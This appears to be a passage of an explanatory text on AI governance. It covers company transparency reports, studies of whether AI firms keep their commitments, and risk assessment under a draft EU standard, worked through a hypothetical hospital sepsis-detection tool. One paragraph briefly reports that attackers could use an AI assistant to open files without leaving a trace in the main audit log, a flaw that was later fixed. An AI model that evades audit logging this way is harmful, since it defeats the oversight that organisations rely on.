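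Microsoft required its teams to give customers the test results and a list of unsupported uses, but did not expressly require them to disclose the error rate they had judged acceptable. A hospital could therefore learn that a tool misses 20% of cases, but not whether Microsoft would have released it if it missed 30%.

### What Microsoft reports in 2026

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a "re-engineered" Standard. It has one chapter for the AI that Microsoft develops and, for the first time, another for AI applications that it obtains from other companies and deploys. Core requirements apply to all models, platforms and applications, and additional ones apply to particular cases, such as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. Microsoft expects this structure to make the rules easier to update. The report only summarises the new requirements,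 so readers cannot tell whether teams still have to document acceptable error rates and rollback times.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", meaning those that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The sepsis tool would qualify. Microsoft also counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release, about ten every working day. Their depth probably varied, because staff first answer a few factual questions and then receive requirements that match the risk.

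Microsoft describes these efforts as part of a shift "from release and point-in-time assessments toward continuous governance". It has written incident response plans for 13 topics and expanded its logging of how AI products behave in use. In 2025 its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The shift is a matter of degree, since the 2022 Standard already required teams to monitor systems and repeat evaluations after release.

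One incident in the report is better evidence of continual assessment than any of the totals, because a reader can follow what went wrong, who noticed and what the company did. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to open files without leaving a trace in the main audit log. Microsoft then searched more than 90 million entries in a second set of logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and corrected it. The finding that no customer came to harm is Microsoft's own.

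### What other companies promise after release

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes seven layers of governance under the company's AI Principles, updated in 2025: research, policies and frameworks, testing, mitigation, launch review and reporting, monitoring and enforcement, and governance forums. After a launch, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse of its consumer products and for ways to improve them. The reviewers draw on usage logs, user feedback and social media posts. In 2025 a specialist team completed more than 350 red-team exercises, in which staff try to make products produce harmful content.

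The German software company SAP published guiding principles in 2018, followed by its *Global AI Ethics Policy* (2022), whose third version took effect on 15 June 2026. SAP says the policy binds all employees and covers the development, deployment and sale of AI. Every proposed use goes through an impact assessment, and SAP may stop those it considers high-risk. Lombana Diaz and Welsch apply the policy to five stages, from the first idea to operations, in *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (2023), which they updated in May 2026.

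The *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) covers a year of work at LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the South Korean group LG. The laboratory assessed about 60 projects, found 219 potential risks and closed about 82% of them, according to *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities*, a summary by the engineering association IEEE. It has linked the roughly 40 risks still open to future projects. In *Responsible AI*, an article on the previous year's assessments, the laboratory listed feedback and monitoring systems among its remedies and admitted that it had not resolved every issue.

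| Company | What it promises after release | Most specific detail |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Monitoring, feedback channels and incident response | Response plans for 13 kinds of incident |
| Google | Continuous monitoring for misuse and possible improvements | Names its sources: logs, user feedback, social media, trusted partners |
| SAP | Ethical checkpoints through to operations | Operations is the last of five stages |
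| LG AI Research | Follow-up on risks that its assessments found | Share of risks closed, and what happens to the rest |

Some promises are narrower. Samsung's *AI Ethics*, for instance, describes a monitoring and alert system for violations of fairness, which would not necessarily detect that an AI system had become less accurate for everyone.

Microsoft gives its staff the clearest duty. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which answers the G7's questions for AI developers, the company wrote that product teams must have repeatable processes for collecting feedback and dealing with problems that arise after release. Google describes what it monitors in more detail than what it must do in response. Neither company's annual report sets a deadline for correcting a fault or an error rate at which the company would withdraw an ordinary product.

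### What the reports count and what they omit

Nearly all the figures in these reports count activity. If the sepsis tool's provider reported this way, it would tell the hospital that it had reviewed the tool twelve times this year. The hospital would learn more from hearing that the tool had missed 120 patients. It would also want to know how many misses the provider had decided to accept, and whether anyone had ever stopped an update because of missed cases.

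Microsoft reports 450 sensitive-use reviews but not how many launches it refused or delayed, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If no review ended in refusal, the reviewers may have been lenient, or the teams may have fixed every problem in time. An increase in reviews could mean greater caution or more products.

Microsoft is also vague about test results. Its staff examined more than 2,000 pictures from a new image generator and judged "only a very small number" potentially harmful. Tests of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other risks, but Microsoft doesn't give a failure rate or say what the resistance was higher than.

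Google reports that its system for detecting diabetic eye disease has supported nearly a million screenings. The company describes careful preparation, including a large study in India and Thailand of how well the system worked for patients there, but does not state how many cases it has missed since then. That figure is probably the most important one for patients and the hardest to collect, because someone would have to examine the people the system cleared.

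LG's reporting is more useful in one respect, because the laboratory discloses how much work is unfinished. Its rule for failing a test is also clear. According to Digital Today's *LG unveils Korean version of universal AI risk taxonomy*, LG checks a model's answers against five criteria for each type of risk, and an answer fails if it violates any of them. LG has tested its own model, EXAONE, this way and is disclosing the results. Its count of closed risks is still hard to judge without knowing how serious the open ones are.

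Companies have some good reasons for withholding information. Attackers can use a detailed failure rate to decide where to attack, and a company that publishes its failures may look worse than a rival that stays silent. But these reasons don't justify every omission. An annual total of refused launches wouldn't help attackers, and customers could see from it whether reviewers ever refuse a launch.

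### Whether companies keep their commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company let outsiders red-team its models, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every answer separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

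The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. The paper gives the average for this promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is compatible with its other findings that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.

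A company can score low without having broken its promise, because the researchers marked a question "no" whenever they did not find enough public evidence, and only one of the eight promises obliged companies to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well and have sensible reasons for keeping the details private. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make neither passed automatically.

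In 2024 a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done to meet their commitments, and all but one replied. Their answers showed progress on red teaming and on marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Wang and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with their own results.

Outsiders need openness from a company before they can check whether it keeps its word. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 points of disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources, and the use and effects of their models after release.

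Part of that fall may come from changes in the method. The researchers rewrote many of the questions, added companies, and gathered the information themselves for six developers, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted its own report. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But some of the decline is real, because several companies stopped disclosing information they had published before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but a year later it did not.

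The most recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Microsoft, SAP and LG were not among the nine. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits, in some cases by making the promise depend on what their competitors did.

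That finding is more informative than the grades, because anyone can compare the old wording of a promise with the new. The grades depend heavily on judgement, as each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The indicators include whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for the time being, neither of which has much to do with keeping promises.

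Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI and that several of the experts share its concerns. Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire. Mistral did not, and told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their model weights. It argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls their situation requires. This is a fair point about controls, but it doesn't explain why Mistral could not publish its own tests and procedures.

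Companies' separate safety frameworks for frontier models have similar problems. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found many commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. Eight of the 20 companies that promised such a framework at the 2024 Seoul summit had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

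### Publicity or duty

Critics of self-regulation argue that principles without outside checks are mainly publicity. The company writes the rule, sets the limit and judges its own compliance, and it can change the rule when keeping it becomes expensive. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have acted when it has changed nothing. The weakened promises to pause support this view. So does the Future of Life Institute's account of how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta now seek military work that they all once ruled out.

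Defenders reply that a published principle creates duties that others, including employees, can invoke. SAP's policy binds all its staff, so an engineer there who refuses to skip an impact assessment can point out that they are following company rules. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. However, such protection depends on the company's conduct. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the way Meta enforces a non-disparagement agreement.

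Customers can copy a company's promise into a contract, and regulators can hold the company to its public statements. Consumer protection law in many countries forbids misleading claims about products, so a company that publishes a precise promise and ignores it takes a legal risk. This risk also gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. Lawmakers have begun to go further for frontier models, and Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly builds the companies' own safety frameworks into reporting requirements.

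It is hard to say which side the evidence favours, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without their commitments. Outside attention seems to have some effect. When the transparency index asked companies for reports in 2024, they disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 points on average, and every company it had also scored the year before published something new. The lower scores in 2025 suggest that the effect fades unless the pressure continues.

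The critics seem right about bare principles, and about reports that only count reviews. The defence is stronger for rules as specific as those of 2022, if someone outside the company can see what the team wrote down. A hospital buying a sepsis tool can ask the provider what the highest miss rate it would accept is, how long it needs to roll back a faulty update and when its last review was, and then put the answers into the contract. A provider with rules like RS1 to RS3 would already have most of this on file.

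## Finding hazards, estimating risks and setting limits

A provider has to work out how a miss affects patients before it can tell a hospital the highest miss rate it would accept. In the EU, many providers will probably follow the procedure in prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing to support Article 9 of the AI Act.

The text is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026, warning that it could change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard. The German comment period ended on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for the draft, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, but CEN and CENELEC have missed deadlines before.

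Most of the method is older than the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC built it on established product-safety practice and took some definitions from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The sepsis tool's provider would recognise nearly every step. The draft's main novelty is counting interference with fundamental rights as a harm, alongside injury and damage to health. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the Commission's Joint Research Centre considers this unique among comparable EU product standards.

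### A first assessment, step by step

The draft covers the criteria for acceptable risk before the analysis of particular risks. This order guards against a provider estimating the risk first and then choosing a limit just above the result. Suppose the sepsis tool's provider first decides that, for every 10,000 admissions, at most two patients may suffer serious harm (death or lasting organ damage) because both the tool and the staff missed their sepsis.

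The provider then works through the steps below.

| Step | Entry for the sepsis tool |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Warn ward staff of likely sepsis in adult patients, in addition to their own checks |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Nurses treat the absence of an alarm as an all-clear |
| System characteristics | Reads free-text notes, detects 80% of cases, wrongly flags 10% of other patients |
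| Hazard | No alarm for a patient who has sepsis |
| Risk scenario | A doctor uses unfamiliar shorthand, the tool stays silent, and a busy nurse skips a check |
| Hazardous situation | A patient has sepsis and nobody is treating it |
| Estimation | How many patients this harms, and how badly |
| Evaluation | Whether the estimate is within the limit |
| Control | Changes to the tool, extra checks, training |
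| Residual risk | What remains of this risk after the controls |
| Overall residual risk | What remains of all the risks together |

The intended purpose includes whatever the provider promises in its sales material, so a brochure about "sepsis detection for the whole hospital" would bring children and maternity patients into the assessment. Misuse can be deliberate or accidental, and the draft has the provider consider every type of user. The draft also places a clause on testing between those on evaluation and control, because a provider needs test results to support its estimates and to find out which controls work.

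A missing alarm leads to harm only if nobody steps in, and writing out the chain of events shows where the provider or the hospital could interrupt it. Retraining the model on the new shorthand would prevent some missing alarms. A different screen might stop nurses from assuming that no alarm means the patient is well, and an extra check would find some overlooked patients.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for linking test results to decisions about deployment, writes the chain as a product:

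expected harm = probability of failure × probability of harm if the failure occurs × average severity of that harm

Each factor needs its own evidence, such as a software test for the first and a study of the ward for the second. Srivastava also accounts separately for harm that occurs without any failure. For example, the sepsis tool might correctly raise an alarm, and the patient might then have a severe allergic reaction to the antibiotic.

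### Two ways of looking for hazards

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. For each one, a team asks how it could fail, why, and with what effect. The team then scores each failure for how often it occurs, how severe the effect is and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the scores into a "risk priority number". Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, had the staff of a children's hospital department try the method on their own work. For the sepsis tool, part of the result might look like this, with scores from 1 to 10:

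| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misreads shorthand and stays silent | 4 | 9 | 7 | 252 |
| Network fault delays a correct alarm | 2 | 9 | 3 | 54 |
| Tool raises a false alarm | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |

The delayed alarm and the false alarm get the same priority number, although a delay could kill a patient and a false alarm mostly wastes time. The scores are also only rankings. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3 but not three times as bad, so the product of the scores is hard to interpret, and Srivastava rules out multiplying ratings of this kind. Many hospital teams address this by also flagging every failure above a certain severity, whatever its priority number.

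Hospitals nevertheless usually choose FMEA, at least in radiotherapy. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of 62 published analyses used it. The priority number above which teams considered a failure high-risk ranged from 20 to 300, partly because they used different scales, so a number from one hospital means little in another.

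System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the interactions between people and technology. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, describes accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than a chain of broken components. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. They then look for actions that would be unsafe to take, to omit or to take at the wrong time, work out why each might happen, and write requirements to prevent them.

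*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to doctors who use AI for diagnosis. The hazards it identifies include automation bias, which is relying too heavily on the system, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting its advice even when it is good. Both could occur with the sepsis tool. For example, a nurse might skip a check because the screen shows no alarm, and in the nurse's experience that has nearly always meant the patient did not have sepsis. If this patient is a case the tool missed, they go untreated, even though the tool is detecting 80% of cases, as its manual specifies. No component has failed, so a team that listed only broken parts would overlook this hazard.

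FMEA and STPA differ less than it seems, because a good FMEA can also cover human and organisational failures. The version in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) covers automation bias, unclear rules about whom to call, and poor control of changes, and has analysts consider what signal would reveal each failure. An STPA can also miss problems. Hagiwara and colleagues deliberately left out data quality and faults in the algorithm, so an analysis with their scope would not find the problem with shorthand.

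STPA can also produce more material than a team can handle. In a 2016 radiosurgery study that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, FMEA identified 132 failures, while STPA identified 83 unsafe actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. A longer list takes more work to review and isn't necessarily better. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies start with one or two people and a single threat, then repeat the analysis once they have added controls. Someone who already works in system safety can learn enough to do this in a few weeks.

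For the sepsis tool, it would be sensible to use FMEA for the path from the notes to the alarm and STPA for what happens on the ward. The results of both methods depend on who takes part. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, four physicists with experience of hazard analysis led the work, and a clinical team of physicists and radiation therapists who worked with the machine helped them define its aims. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tried four language models as a further source of ideas, because FMEA takes a lot of time and relies heavily on experts' experience.

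### Estimating the risk from missed cases

The sepsis tool misses 120 patients a year. Suppose the provider has studied wards where nurses still do their own screening rounds and found that staff there overlook 10% of the patients the tool misses. Suppose also that a quarter of the overlooked patients suffer serious harm.

120 × 10% × 25% = 3 serious harms a year

That exceeds the limit of two, so the provider and the hospital agree on a second check, in which another nurse looks at every patient once per shift. If this finds half of the patients whom staff would otherwise overlook, the number overlooked falls from 12 to six and the estimate falls to 1.5.

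| Second check | Share of tool's misses that staff overlook at first | Patients still overlooked | Serious harms a year | Within the limit of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10% | 12 | 3 | No |
| Yes | 10% | 6 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Yes | 20% | 12 | 3 | No |

If nurses in fact overlook 20%, the estimate with the second check returns to three. It exceeds the limit once they overlook more than about 13%. Whether the tool is acceptable therefore depends on the share that nurses overlook, which testing the software cannot measure.

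The number also has to come from the patients the tool misses. They are probably harder to diagnose than other sepsis patients, because they have sparse notes or no fever, and nurses may miss them for the same reasons. If nurses overlook 10% of all sepsis patients, they may well overlook 20% of this group. A provider that used the figure for all sepsis patients would be assuming that the nurses and the tool make unrelated mistakes.

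False alarms can also raise the estimate. Of the tool's 1,420 alarms a year, 940 are false. If each false alarm takes a nurse 20 minutes, that is more than 300 hours a year, some of it taken from the screening rounds in which staff find patients the tool misses. If staff then overlooked 14% of those patients instead of 10%, the estimate would rise to 2.1, even with the second check. That would exceed the provider's limit on missed cases, even though the tool itself missed no more patients than before.

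Staff may also stop believing the alarms, since two out of three are wrong. If they dismissed 2% of the 480 correct ones, about ten more patients a year would go without prompt treatment. If the second check found half of these patients and a quarter of the rest were seriously harmed, that would add about 1.2 serious harms a year. An assessment that treated false alarms only as a nuisance would omit these harms.

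### Which controls come first

The draft standard has a clause on the order of preference among controls, which in Article 9 of the AI Act runs from design through protection to information and training. Providers must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu. For the sepsis tool, the order might look like this:

- **Design:** retrain the model on more kinds of shorthand, and replace the reassuring blank space on the screen with the time of the tool's last reading.
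- **Protection:** add the second check and a lost-connection warning.
- **Information and training:** tell nurses that the tool misses one case in five, and practise what to do when it is silent.

Design changes come before training in this order because they work even for a nurse on a night shift who joined the ward yesterday, while training works only for people who had it and remember it. Design changes are also cheapest at the start. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which is about an AI system that warns of gas leaks, makes the usual engineering argument that considering safety early avoids expensive refitting later.

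In practice, people often add another procedure instead. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that the measures hospital teams recommended tended to add to the department's workload. The second check also takes nurses' time, and if the hospital hires nobody to do that check, the first one may get worse. The provider would then have to estimate the risk again with the control in place, since a control can create a new hazard.

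The second check is a protective measure for the hospital, but the provider can only tell the hospital to do it. For the provider, the check is therefore closer to information, the weakest kind of control. The estimate of 1.5 holds only in hospitals that do the check, and for any that skip it the estimate returns to three. A careful provider would make the check a written condition of use and look harder for a design change that didn't depend on it.

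Even when each risk is within its limit, the provider has to add them up. Missed cases account for 1.5 serious harms a year and dismissed alarms for 1.2. If one false alarm in 1,000 led to a serious reaction to an unnecessary antibiotic, that would add about 0.9. Each figure is below two, but the total is about 3.6. The draft has separate clauses on criteria for the overall residual risk because a provider could otherwise divide one large risk into several small ones and accept them all.

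The total harm also depends on how many hospitals use the tool. At 1.5 serious harms per hospital a year, a tool used in 100 hospitals of this size would seriously harm 150 people annually. Each hospital would see one or two cases, and only the provider could see the total.

### Who sets the limit

The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify an acceptable level. As late as February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still described a standard that went further, with methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieved an acceptable level of risk.

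Article 9 of the EU AI Act doesn't define "acceptable" risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) found no specific method for calculating risk in the official documents, from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

"Objective" criteria are less strict than they sound, because evidence can show how many patients a tool harms, but someone still has to decide how many are too many. The draft defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". This leaves a company to judge those values for a product it wants to sell. It could pick a limit that its system already meets, as could the Microsoft teams that set their own error rates in 2022.

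Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, point out that commercial providers have an interest in resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs. They don't think standards bodies would solve this, because industry insiders with little experience of human rights dominate the committees. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) raised similar doubts about the bodies' expertise and legitimacy, although it called its own research inconclusive. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* recommends stronger representation of civil society and academics in standard-setting. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want the people affected to have a say, and they want more guidance from regulators, who have the political standing to decide which risks are acceptable.

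A provider should not be the only judge of a risk that falls on other people, though there is a case for letting it propose criteria first, since it knows the system best. The draft describes consultation as useful when a provider defines its criteria, and it allows advocacy groups or independent experts to speak for those affected. For the sepsis tool, the provider could show the limit of two to patients' representatives and several hospitals before adopting it.

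*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), which concerns AI systems whose behaviour departs from what people intended, offers a useful test for such a meeting. It argues that a residual risk is acceptable only if there are credible limits to the harm and somebody can justify the risk that remains. The fact that some risk is inevitable is not enough. The provider would have to explain why it stopped at 1.5 serious harms when a third check might have halved the number again.

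### Fixed limits, reasonable practicability and existing practice

A fixed numerical limit is the easiest kind to check, but it gives a provider no reason to improve once it is below the limit, even if the next improvement would cost almost nothing.

The principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, deals with that problem by requiring every further precaution unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that some people hold that the greater the risk, the larger the disproportion must be to justify omitting a precaution. Suppose each additional check in the hospital costs €600,000 a year and finds half of the patients whom the previous checks missed.

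| Added check | Serious harms that remain | Serious harms it avoids | Cost per harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.5 | 1.5 | €400,000 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | €800,000 |
| Fourth | 0.375 | 0.375 | €1,600,000 |

A hospital with a fixed limit of two would stop after the second check. If it used ALARP, valued avoiding a serious harm at €400,000 and considered a cost of more than three times that grossly disproportionate, it would add a third check but not a fourth. Both the value and the multiple are choices, so under ALARP people would have to argue about these two numbers instead of a fixed limit.

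European regulators have resisted such calculations before. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount that in 2010 the Commission objected to the way ISO 14971 let manufacturers weigh costs. Manufacturers then had to reduce risks "as far as possible", regardless of cost. The organisations that certify devices said they were unsure where to stop. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document, so manufacturers seem to have continued weighing costs out of sight.

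The Commission proposed the same words for the AI Act, while Parliament wanted risks "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final text uses "technically feasible" for design measures and leaves out "reasonably", so it is unclear how far a provider may take costs into account. A provider that does so should at least explain this in the main file, where an authority can dispute it.

A comparison with existing practice can give a very different answer from either approach. Suppose that before the hospital bought the tool, staff overlooked 60 of its 600 sepsis patients each year, and one in four of those 60 suffered serious harm, which made 15 serious harms a year. With the tool but no second check, the estimate is three. If the hospital applied a fixed limit of two, it would have to reject the tool and return to 15 serious harms a year.

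This is a strong argument against applying a fixed limit without considering the alternative. Srivastava likewise measures the additional harm from a system against a stated baseline. But under this comparison, a tool that left 14 serious harms would pass even if a cheap change could halve that number. The comparison also assumes that staff behave as they did before. If nurses came to rely on the tool so much that they overlooked half of the patients it missed, there would be 60 overlooked patients and 15 serious harms, the same as without the tool.

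The approaches work better together. The comparison shows whether the tool is worth having, ALARP shows whether the provider has stopped reducing risk too early, and a fixed limit gives the hospital a number to monitor afterwards.

### Where fundamental rights don't fit

This arithmetic is hard to apply to fundamental rights. Suppose 60 of the 600 sepsis patients need an interpreter, and their notes are shorter as a result. The tool detects 80% of cases overall but only 60% of theirs.

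| | Sepsis cases | Missed by the tool | Serious harms a year with the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who need an interpreter | 60 | 24 | 0.3 |
| Other patients | 540 | 96 | 1.2 |
| Total | 600 | 120 | 1.5 |

The total is still 1.5, well within the limit, but patients with sepsis who need an interpreter face more than twice the risk that other sepsis patients do. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on several grounds, including language. A limit on total harm would never reveal this inequality, and even with a separate limit for each group, it would still be unclear how much inequality is lawful.

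Under the draft's definitions, a number cannot settle whether a risk to rights is acceptable. Nobody may limit an absolute right under any circumstances, so no rate of violation is acceptable. The law permits interference with a qualified right under certain conditions, and an interference that does not meet them is unlawful however rarely it happens. An interference also need not cause damage. If the sepsis tool let the provider's staff read psychiatric notes without permission, it would interfere with patients' privacy even if nobody suffered from it.

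ALARP is no better if it lets a provider argue that respecting a right costs too much. Srivastava's method excludes this argument because it doesn't trade categorical prohibitions for business benefit or convert non-monetary harms into money to add them to financial ones. Comparing a system with existing practice is just as doubtful, because an AI recruiter can still discriminate even if it improves on the managers it replaces by discriminating less.

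Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank on such a system for *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). They found parts of the product-safety approach difficult to reconcile with the protection of rights, and they turned the law's requirements into guiding questions instead of a score. The draft also has an annex on criteria for interference with rights. A provider could first ask whether the law permits the interference at all, and try to reduce it only if the answer is yes. Both steps should involve a lawyer and the people affected, as well as the engineers.

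### When the probabilities are guesses

The most common objection to risk estimates is that, for new or rare harms, the probabilities are guesswork. A new tool has no long record of use from which to estimate them. Multiplying three guesses only produces another guess, yet a figure such as 1.5 looks more certain than the assumptions behind it. A provider that wants to sell its tool can also adjust the guesses until the estimated risk is acceptable.

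Much of this is right, particularly for rare events. If the tool runs for 300 days without freezing, the true rate could still be as high as one freeze in 100 days, because a tool with that rate would run for 300 days without freezing about 5% of the time. A year of testing gives almost no information about the risk of an event that might happen once in ten years and harm dozens of patients.

A partial answer is to give ranges. Suppose the provider believes that staff overlook between 5% and 20% of the tool's misses, and that between 15% and 40% of overlooked patients suffer serious harm. With the second check, the estimate runs from about 0.5 to 4.8 a year, so the provider cannot honestly claim to be within the limit of two. Changing only the staff figure moves the estimate between 0.8 and 3, while changing only the share who suffer harm moves it between 0.9 and 2.4. A month spent observing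 nurses would therefore probably help more than a month spent refining the medical data.

Where there are no data, the provider can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for estimates. It might ask several experienced nurses separately for a lowest, highest and most likely figure, and have them explain their reasons before combining the answers. Some of the radiotherapy teams that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed took their probabilities from experts. Expert elicitation is better than one engineer's guess, but experts who trained in the same hospitals can all be wrong in the same direction.

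A provider can examine a scenario without estimating its probability. It can ask what would happen if the network failed on a holiday night with half the usual staff, and whether anyone would notice in time. If several patients could die before morning, a backup is worth having whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 10,000. STPA works in this way, and *RL-STPA* describes it as a worst-case method. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes a related principle, that the strictness of controls should depend on how uncertain a risk is as well as how severe. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models often go further and set limits on what a model can do, rather than on the harm they expect from it.

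Estimates can also improve with use, though more slowly than people tend to hope. If the true average is 1.5 serious harms a year, the hospital will still see three or more in about one year in five by chance. If the true average is three, it will see two or fewer in about two years in five, so one good year is only weak evidence that the true average is low. Counting all the patients whom everyone overlooked, harmed or not, gives four times as many events to learn from. The provider should record each assumption with its source and the value at which the decision would change. For the share that staff overlook, that value is about 13%.

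The objection is strongest when a provider presents a single number as a finding, and weaker against making an estimate at all. A provider that releases the tool without an estimate still relies on assumptions about nurses, and nobody can check those assumptions if the provider never wrote them down.

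## Testing reliability and robustness before release

The risk estimate for the sepsis tool depends on a detection rate of 80%. Before a hospital relies on that figure, the provider has to test the tool on patients like the hospital's and on records as incomplete as its own. The provider also has to find out how the rate changes under ordinary changes in conditions, such as a new group of doctors or a failed network link, and run separate tests for deliberate attacks.

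### Stating what the test should prove

Nobody can test the statement "the tool is robust". The provider first has to turn it into the kind of four-part claim that Owotogbe and colleagues call for, such as this one:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The whole tool, from the patient record to the alarm on the ward screen |
| Behaviour | Raises an alarm for patients with sepsis |
| Condition | Doctors who trained elsewhere write the notes in their own shorthand |
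| Criterion | Detects at least 80% of cases and wrongly flags at most 10% of other patients |

The criterion has two parts because a high detection rate isn't enough by itself, since a tool that raised an alarm for every patient would detect every case. The entry for the system matters too, because testers who feed a file of notes straight into the model learn nothing about the network or the ward screen, and some failures arise only when the components work together.

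Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records and drew 43 audit requirements from the 74 studies they selected. They asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements, and 81.2% of the ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components that outside suppliers control. The ratings are good evidence that practitioners find the list sensible, but the researchers have not yet evaluated it in real audits. Their database searches required terms such as "interview" or "survey", so the searches may have missed purely technical work.

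### How many patients a claim needs

Suppose a test includes 200 patients with sepsis and the tool detects 170 of them, or 85%. That looks comfortably above 80%, but a different 200 patients would have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could plausibly have moved it. For a share *p* of *n* cases, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for percentages, has the limits

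(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Sepsis patients in the test | Detected | 95% interval | Supports "at least 80%"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 170 (85%) | 79% to 89% | Not yet |
| 400 | 340 (85%) | 81% to 88% | Yes |

Results from 400 patients with sepsis support the claim, and a careful provider would promise "at least 80%" rather than 85%. But only 6% of admissions involve sepsis, so the provider needs about 6,700 admissions to find 400 cases, or eight months' worth at this hospital. It should also choose the number of patients in advance. If it kept adding patients and stopped as soon as the whole interval was above 80%, an inadequate tool would get many chances to pass by luck.

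Ruling out rare failures takes even more data. If the software processes 3,000 independent admissions without crashing, its true failure rate could still be about 0.1%, or ten patients a year at this hospital. This estimate uses a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn that a common way of estimating the error gives zero whenever every trial succeeds, even though the system may still fail.

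### Test data from the same hospitals and from others

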